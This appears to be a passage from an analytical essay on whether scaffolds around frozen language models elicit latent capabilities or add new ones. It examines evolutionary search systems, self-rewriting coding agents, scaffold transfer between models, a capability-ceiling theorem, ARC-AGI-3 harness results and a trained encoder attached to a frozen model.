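| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

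AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $100. Matching the model and the spending rules out a stronger model or a larger budget as the explanation. Also at equal spending, its programs would have placed first in all five past programming contests tested, although CORAL scored higher on one.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also compared the systems on eleven optimisation tasks, where AgentDiscover led on seven and tied on four. Here the limit was 100 submitted candidates, but AgentDiscover's agent can run its own experiments before submitting. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of the resources used, for much the same reason as in the IBM study.

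Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that every entry in these comparisons is a single run. The small margins mean little, given how much results varied between runs for Gupta and colleagues. The margin on the simulated processor is larger, but without repeated runs it's hard to know how much of it was luck.

If the result holds up, it is a problem for both sides. The agent can use standard search algorithms because the model's training text described them, so part of the search strategy now comes from the weights, which favours elicitation. But CORAL also lets agents direct the search, and it did worse on the simulated processor than EvoX, where agents don't direct it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their advantage over CORAL to the database and the fresh contexts, both of which people designed.

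### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The searches above look for solutions to a problem. A similar search can look for a better scaffold, and a frozen model can write the candidates.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and kept it if it could still edit code.

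On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. A drop of this size on the full benchmark is unsurprising, since the search kept whichever agent scored highest on a small sample, and such scores are partly luck.

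Some of the changes made existing skills easier to use. The early agent could only view or replace entire files, while later versions could view a few lines and replace a short piece of text. A model that knows how to fix a bug but garbles a long file while rewriting it would gain from this without learning anything. Other changes used more computation by having the agent make several attempts at a task and call a model to choose between them. Measuring how much the rest of the scaffold contributed would require giving the original agent the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing.

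When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the search in which the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest agent, because one bad change made later changes harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

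*DIVE* (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2026) evolves written advice and leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged. The frozen model attempts practice problems, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the model writes a "skill" that describes useful methods, common mistakes and ways to check an answer. The model then revises these skills over many rounds. No stronger model takes part. DIVE finally selects up to ten skills that complement each other. For a new question, the model writes one answer using each skill, ranks the answers, and returns the top-ranked one.

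The table shows average percentage accuracy over six sets of mathematical and logical problems. GEPA optimises prompts, and self-consistency takes a majority vote over several answers.

| Method | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 52.3 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GEPA | 55.1 | 77.6 | 65.7 |
| Self-consistency | 67.7 | 86.8 | 69.0 |
| DIVE, one skill | 60.7 | 81.9 | 71.7 |
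| DIVE, ten skills | 81.5 | 96.4 | 86.1 |

DIVE beats GEPA by 19 to 26 points with ten skills, but by only 4 to 6 points with one skill, which is the closer comparison. Most of the advantage over prompt optimisation therefore appears only when the model has ten answers to choose from. On Calcudoku, a number puzzle, GPT-5-nano scored 36.8% with one skill and 84.8% with ten. A finished grid is easy to check against the rules, so ranking ten answers probably helps more here than on most tasks. Applying the same ranking to ten answers written under one skill would show how much the variety of skills matters.

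Xiong and colleagues also report that, with Qwen3-8B on contest mathematics and Sudoku, DIVE produced substantially larger gains than either fine-tuning on examples or GRPO, with fewer practice attempts. If so, the skills probably brought out methods the model already had, since the model wrote the skills itself and the checker told it only which answers were right. Practice attempts are only part of the computation, though, because the ten-skill version writes ten answers to every new question, whereas a fine-tuned model can write one.

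### Scaffolds that help a second model

If a scaffold found by a search with one model also helps another model, either the scaffold contains part of the ability, or both models had the ability and the scaffold made it easier to use.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two other models.

| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
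| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The gains range from 10 to 40 points, and the largest was for a model not used in the search. If the scaffold alone solved the tasks, every model would get a similar score. With the original agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which suggests that the agent's crude tools limited both models. The improvements also carried over to other tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the original. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

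The Polyglot result was itself a case of transfer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications, and o3-mini was the model tested. The rise from 14.2% to 30.7% therefore came from one frozen model using a scaffold written by another.

Moving a scaffold to another model doesn't always help. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models with different scaffolds. On a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and made others worse. A scaffold that suits one model's usual behaviour may interfere with another's, so a failure to transfer is poor evidence that the second model lacks the ability.

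Written advice is a harder case than tools because a page of text can teach a method. Xiong and colleagues report that DIVE's skills transfer between models of different sizes and families and let GPT-5-nano match or beat the larger GPT-5. But GPT-5 answered with ordinary prompts, so the comparison is between a small model with the skills and a large one without them.

In a more careful test, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, work on the transaction-scheduling task, and made two copies of each run's state at three points. One copy continued with advice from the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which had read the records of Haiku's earlier sessions, and the other continued without it. With the advice, Haiku beat its previous best within two candidates in 73% of the 15 pairs, compared with 33% without it. After two more rounds, the advised run was ahead in 10 pairs, level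 in 2 and behind in 3. The 15 pairs came from only five runs, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The advice could have contained ideas that only Opus would have had, or it could have been a good summary of what Haiku had already found. A third copy, in which Haiku wrote advice for itself after reading the same records, would help to tell these two possibilities apart.

The same idea works for any artefact. An experimenter can run a second model on new tasks in three ways at the same token cost: with no artefact, with the one the first model's search produced, and with one the second model wrote from the task description alone. The second model should write several versions, and the experimenter should average their results, because picking the best by score would bring in information from the evaluator. If the second model's own versions work as well as the imported one, it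 already had what the imported one contains. If the imported one works much better, its content was probably new to the second model and came from the first model's weights or from the evaluator's verdicts during the search.

Two more measurements would make the result easier to interpret. One is the second model's coverage over many tries with and without the artefact, as in the experiment Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed for scaffolds. The other is the score of a much weaker model with the same artefact. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, most of the second model's score comes from the artefact.

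### A gap of 28 points between scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold matters when the model stays the same. It tested five models on two levels of GAIA, with three scaffolds and three attempts per question. The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three roles. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

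For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder level, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart, the largest gap in the study. That figure leaves out the many attempts that a software bug ended early, so it is right only if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Most of these crashes happened with the two planning scaffolds, which completed only 82% and 79% of their attempts. If the crashed attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may be due to the tools and not to planning.

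The gap varied a lot between models. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, it was only 6 points. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted before running the study that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

A single score for Opus on GAIA is therefore partly a score for its scaffold. The 28-point gain alone can't tell us whether the better scaffold elicited a capability or supplied one, because very different changes can produce the same gain. Suppose the score rises from 40% to 68% on 100 questions. The better scaffold might raise the chance of success on every question from 40% to 68%. Or the model might always answer the same 40 questions correctly with either scaffold, and the better scaffold might add 28 that it could never answer before. The table shows the share of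 questions that the model answers correctly at least once in each case.

| | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question becomes easier | 40% → 68% | 78% → 97% | 99% → nearly 100% |
| 28 questions become possible | 40% → 68% | 40% → 68% | 40% → 68% |

In the first case, the gap nearly closes with more tries, as it did when Kim and colleagues tested harnesses on legal charges, and "elicitation" describes the result well. In the second case, the gap stays open. Starace's three attempts per question are enough to start looking for this difference, but too few to show that any one question is beyond the model's ability.

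Even if a gap between the two scaffolds remained after hundreds of tries, we would need to look more closely at the questions behind it. Many GAIA questions require facts from the web, and the better scaffold may simply have found pages that the other never reached, as with the article on George Litto.

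## Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the whole system

People who think that scaffolding only elicits capabilities don't have to explain every gap between two scaffolds separately. They can give one argument that covers all of them:

1. The weights stay the same whatever the scaffold does.
2. A scaffold can use the weights only by sending prompts and collecting samples.
3. So for any set of weights, there is a best result that a scaffold could reach with them.
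4. A better scaffold only brings the system closer to this ceiling, which the weights had already set.
5. So the capability was latent in the weights all along.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a formal version of the ceiling, although they don't conclude that the capability was latent.

### The ceiling as a theorem

They describe a self-improving system as a pair S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which the system may rewrite. A function V gives every draft of a program a quality score between 0 and 1. Suppose that round t of revision raises the expected score by at least ηₜ, starting from a first draft z₀. Since no score can exceed 1, the gains have a fixed total:

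$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

If the maximum score is 1 and the first draft scores 0.4, later gains can total at most 0.6. A system could therefore gain 0.01 per round for at most 60 rounds, and in the long run its gains must shrink toward zero.

Two assumptions connect this to frozen models. The first, M1, is that rewriting the scaffold without changing W can enlarge the set of changes the system can reach. For example, an agent may be stuck because one test fails at random. If it writes a script that runs the test in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds, it can check patches that it couldn't check before.

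The other assumption, M2, is that the weights impose an ultimate ceiling V*(W):

$$V(z)\le V^*(W)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ reachable by a scaffold the model can construct}$$

From these assumptions, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive Corollary 4: the system levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can take it higher. Before then, it may still improve in sudden jumps as the scaffold grows, so they want auditors to monitor changes to both the scaffold and the model.

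The proof assistant Lean confirmed the algebra, but that check can't establish whether M1 and M2 are true of real agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that nobody has measured either one.

### What the measurements show

Their experiment tests a weaker claim, that current coding agents level off. They used 55 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite and 1,650 runs, tracked the best score so far on each bug, and averaged the gain over all bugs. The three rounds after the first added 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, and 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 for Claude Sonnet.

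Part of this decline occurs because the software stopped calling the model once a bug's tests all passed and counted the remaining rounds as gains of zero. When Sonnet received the fullest feedback, only 49 of its 275 runs still had anything to fix by the last round.

They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session was a series of commits (saved sets of changes) less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed fell over the session. They estimated that each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

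However, 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers had AI tools show much the same pattern, with a figure of 86%. People also make large changes first and then tidy up, which doesn't show that they have reached the limit of their ability. The amount of code changed is a poor measure of its quality.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they did not run, that would avoid these problems by running every round even after a success. It would add abilities to the scaffold one at a time to see whether the system can then solve new bugs.

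A positive result would support M1 by showing that a scaffold can extend what the system can do while the weights stay frozen. The best scaffold in the experiment would give only a lower bound on the ceiling, V*(W), since someone might build a better one.

### Does the ceiling depend on the weights?

Every system trivially has a ceiling, meaning a least upper bound on its scores, because V cannot exceed 1. This is true even of UNIFORM and of a system that retrains its own weights every night. The argument requires the stronger claim that the ceiling is below 1 on the tasks that matter and that the weights determine its value.

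This stronger claim fails if scaffolds are unrestricted. A scaffold that contains a chess engine can ignore the model and play the engine's moves, so the system plays superhuman chess even with UNIFORM's weights. The ceiling is then the same for all weights and gives no information about any of them. The argument's second step doesn't rule this out, because a scaffold that uses the weights only through prompts and samples can still do its own computation between calls.

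Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues avoid this case by counting only scaffolds that the model can construct, but the meaning of "can" is in dispute. If any nonzero chance of success is enough, UNIFORM can construct a chess engine, since it might output one by luck. If reliable success under some prompt is enough, a model that can run any program given the right prompt has no real ceiling either. If the model must succeed within k tries, the ceiling depends on k. We therefore can't use V*(W) to find out what a model can do, because we need to know that before we can define V*(W).

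Even with a sensible limit on tries, the ceiling depends on tools, feedback and computing time. Suppose an agent has to open an encrypted file whose password is eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion possibilities. If the agent can run code, it can write a loop that tries them all, which takes 58 hours at a million guesses per second. With one hour of computing, its chance of success is 1.7%. If it can't run code, or can't check whether a guess is right, it has almost no chance.

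Any model that can write a ten-line loop has the same chance in each of these situations. On this task, the tools, feedback and time determine the best possible result, and the weights hardly matter. The weights probably matter a great deal on tasks such as writing a persuasive legal brief, where there is no quick check to put in a loop.

A defender can repair the argument by specifying the tools, the kind of feedback and the budget. Under those conditions, there is a best expected score that the model's own scaffolds can reach, and two models may differ in it. This score is useful, but it makes a capability relative to the conditions, so we can no longer say simply that the weights had the capability.

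### Being able to get there and being there already

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the weights do set a ceiling. It still doesn't follow that the capability was latent.

An untrained network with random weights has a ceiling, the best result that training could reach given its size and design. If moving closer to a ceiling set in advance were enough to make a capability latent, training would only elicit what the random weights already had, and nobody believes this. The defender will reply that training changes the weights and scaffolding doesn't. That is true, but it only restates the weak reading, and the argument no longer depends on the ceiling.

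A person who knows no Portuguese may be able to learn to speak it well with two years of lessons, but she can't speak it yet. What a frozen model could do with the best scaffold anyone might build is often closer to what she could learn than to what she can do now.

The comparison with lessons is imperfect because lessons change the learner, while a frozen model stays the same. Whatever the system learns is stored in the scaffold's notes, tools and examples, and is lost if someone deletes them. When a system performs well only with its notes, it seems more accurate to say that the model and the notes together have the skill, and that the model has the ability to use notes of that kind.

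Some scaffolds, such as one that only trims answers to the expected format, involve nothing like learning. A person who mumbles the right answer doesn't learn it when someone asks her to speak up. In these cases it is right to conclude that the capability was latent, but not because of the ceiling.

### Where the model ends

So far, "the model" has meant the function from tokens to scores, as Harding and Sharadin define it. They justify this boundary with what they call the fixed point perspective, in which a feature of the surrounding software counts as part of the model to the extent that all evaluations hold it fixed. The weights belong to the model because they stay the same, while the prompt, the temperature and sometimes even the tokenizer are background conditions because researchers vary them.

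This rule is their reason for treating a complex enough scaffold as a new model. But the rule supports treating a scaffold as part of the model when people always use and test the two together, however complex the scaffold is. A one-sentence instruction that a company inserts before every conversation, and that no tester can remove, is a fixed point, while an elaborate scaffold that researchers replace every week isn't.

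The rule also makes the boundary depend on what testers happen to do. If a company offers a model only through its own application, every test includes the application's hidden instructions and filters, so they count as part of the model. If the company later gives researchers direct access, the same instructions and filters become background conditions, although the software has not changed. This may not worry Harding and Sharadin, who judge such conventions by how useful they are for evaluating models.

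Harding and Sharadin use the example of a content filter to show why it helps to distinguish the model from the whole system. Suppose a filter blocks all the hate speech a model is about to produce. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin say the model keeps it. They compare this with a vase in thick bubble wrap. You can't break the vase while it is wrapped, but you still have the general ability to break vases.

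Most people would accept that the system here lacks an ability that the model has. If software around a model can take an ability away from the system while the model keeps it, software should also be able to give the system an ability that the model lacks. Anyone who denies this needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

Harding and Sharadin's distinction between what a model can do and what people can do by using it is also useful for scaffolds. The researchers who built FunSearch were able to find a cap set of 512 vectors using Codey, whether or not Codey had any latent ability to find it. For someone worried about misuse, what users can do with a model is often what matters, and that depends on which scaffolds they can get or build.

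### One model with two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports tests of the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces long conversations with a summary.

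| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The technology news site TNW credits the software in an article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

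OpenAI had given the opposite explanation for an earlier model's results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% once OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI concludes that much of the model's confusion was "not inherent to the model itself".

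OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its explanation is plausible and fits ARC Prize's figures for Astra. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total, as we would expect if Astra no longer had to repeat its earlier thinking.

The headline's choice between harness and model is a false one, as the scores of the two models show.

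| | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games. Still, the older model stayed far below 99.9% even with a harness that keeps the reasoning, and the newer model did not reach 99.9% without one. We also cannot say how many of the 86.6 points between the lowest and highest scores are due to the model and how many to the harness, because the split depends on which we change first. The model accounts for 49.4 points and the harness for 37.2 if we change the model first, but the model accounts for 61.6 and the harness for 25.0 if we change the harness first.

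The adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, sometimes condensed, so the ideas about how to play came from the weights and from what happened in the game. That is a good reason to count the gain as elicitation. Harding and Sharadin would also favour the adapter's score as evidence of what Astra can do, because it comes from the conditions that suit Astra best.

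ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Neither score is due to the weights alone, because learning a game over hundreds of actions requires some kind of memory and the weights store nothing between calls. Learning a game over many actions is therefore a capability of the model together with a memory, while making a good next move, given a full record of its earlier reasoning, is a capability of the model.

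In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program for navigation, another for combat and a third for the patrols. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no way to run code. A defender of the strong reading would credit the weights instead, because under Corollary 4 the tools are scaffolds that the model constructed, so anything done with them lies within the model's own ceiling.

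### A trained part attached to a frozen model

All the scaffolds in the ARC-AGI-3 tests are ordinary software. In *INTACT*, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) attach a second neural network, called the encoder, to a frozen language model. The encoder has 107 million parameters, less than 4% as many as the 3-billion-parameter models in the study. It takes the frozen model's hidden states for a question as input and produces 16 vectors, which the software inserts after the question as if they were tokens. The frozen model then writes out its reasoning and answer as usual.

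Tire and colleagues first trained the encoder to produce vectors that have the same effect on the language model as the opening steps of a worked solution. They then trained it further with rewards for correct final answers. The language model's weights stayed frozen in both stages. On GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 79.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 72.3% to 83.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. More than half of the larger model's gain probably came from fixing a formatting problem. That model often kept writing after it had given its answer, and with its usual chat format it scored 78.4% without the encoder.

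The encoder violates the argument's assumption that a scaffold uses the weights only through prompts and samples, because it reads the model's internal states and feeds the model vectors that don't correspond to any words. One could drop the assumption and still say that the encoder only brings out what the frozen model already had. A control experiment by Tire and colleagues gives some idea of how far this is true. They trained 16 vectors that were the same for every question, so the vectors could not contain anything specific to one problem. The table shows average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B on 12 benchmarks.

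| | Mathematics | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 68.8% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Same 16 vectors for every question | 70.9% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
| Encoder | 71.1% | 73.6% | 61.6% |

The gains from the fixed vectors are probably elicitation, since 16 vectors could hardly teach a model several branches of science. In mathematics, these vectors account for nearly all of the improvement. In science and commonsense, the encoder's responses to individual questions add a further 9 and 13 points, respectively. The encoder may have learned some science from its training data, but that data included no commonsense problems, which suggests that the encoder mostly helped the model use commonsense knowledge it already had.

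The frozen model clearly accounts for most of the performance. With encoders of the same design and the same training data, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 48.7% on GSM8K, about 31 points below the 3-billion-parameter model. But nothing in the method limits the size of the encoder. A much larger one could solve each problem itself and put the answer into the vectors, so that the frozen model only had to output it. The highest score possible with any scaffold would then depend on the encoder.

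If the ceiling includes only scaffolds that the model can construct, this encoder doesn't count because researchers trained it. Oddly, the same encoder would count if a coding agent with access to graphics chips ran the training program. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish rewriting the scaffold, which leaves the weights W unchanged, from training during use, which changes W and so can raise the ceiling. INTACT has features of both because it keeps the original weights unchanged but adds new trained ones.

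Harding and Sharadin's approach gives a clearer answer because they distinguish models by their parameters and architecture. The combination of Llama and encoder differs from Llama in both, so it is a new model, just as a fine-tuned copy is. Tire and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B directly, on a different set of worked solutions, and the copy reached 82.9% on GSM8K. Few people would credit the original model with the copy's score just because training started from its weights. It is hard to see why storing the newly trained parameters in a separate file should matter.
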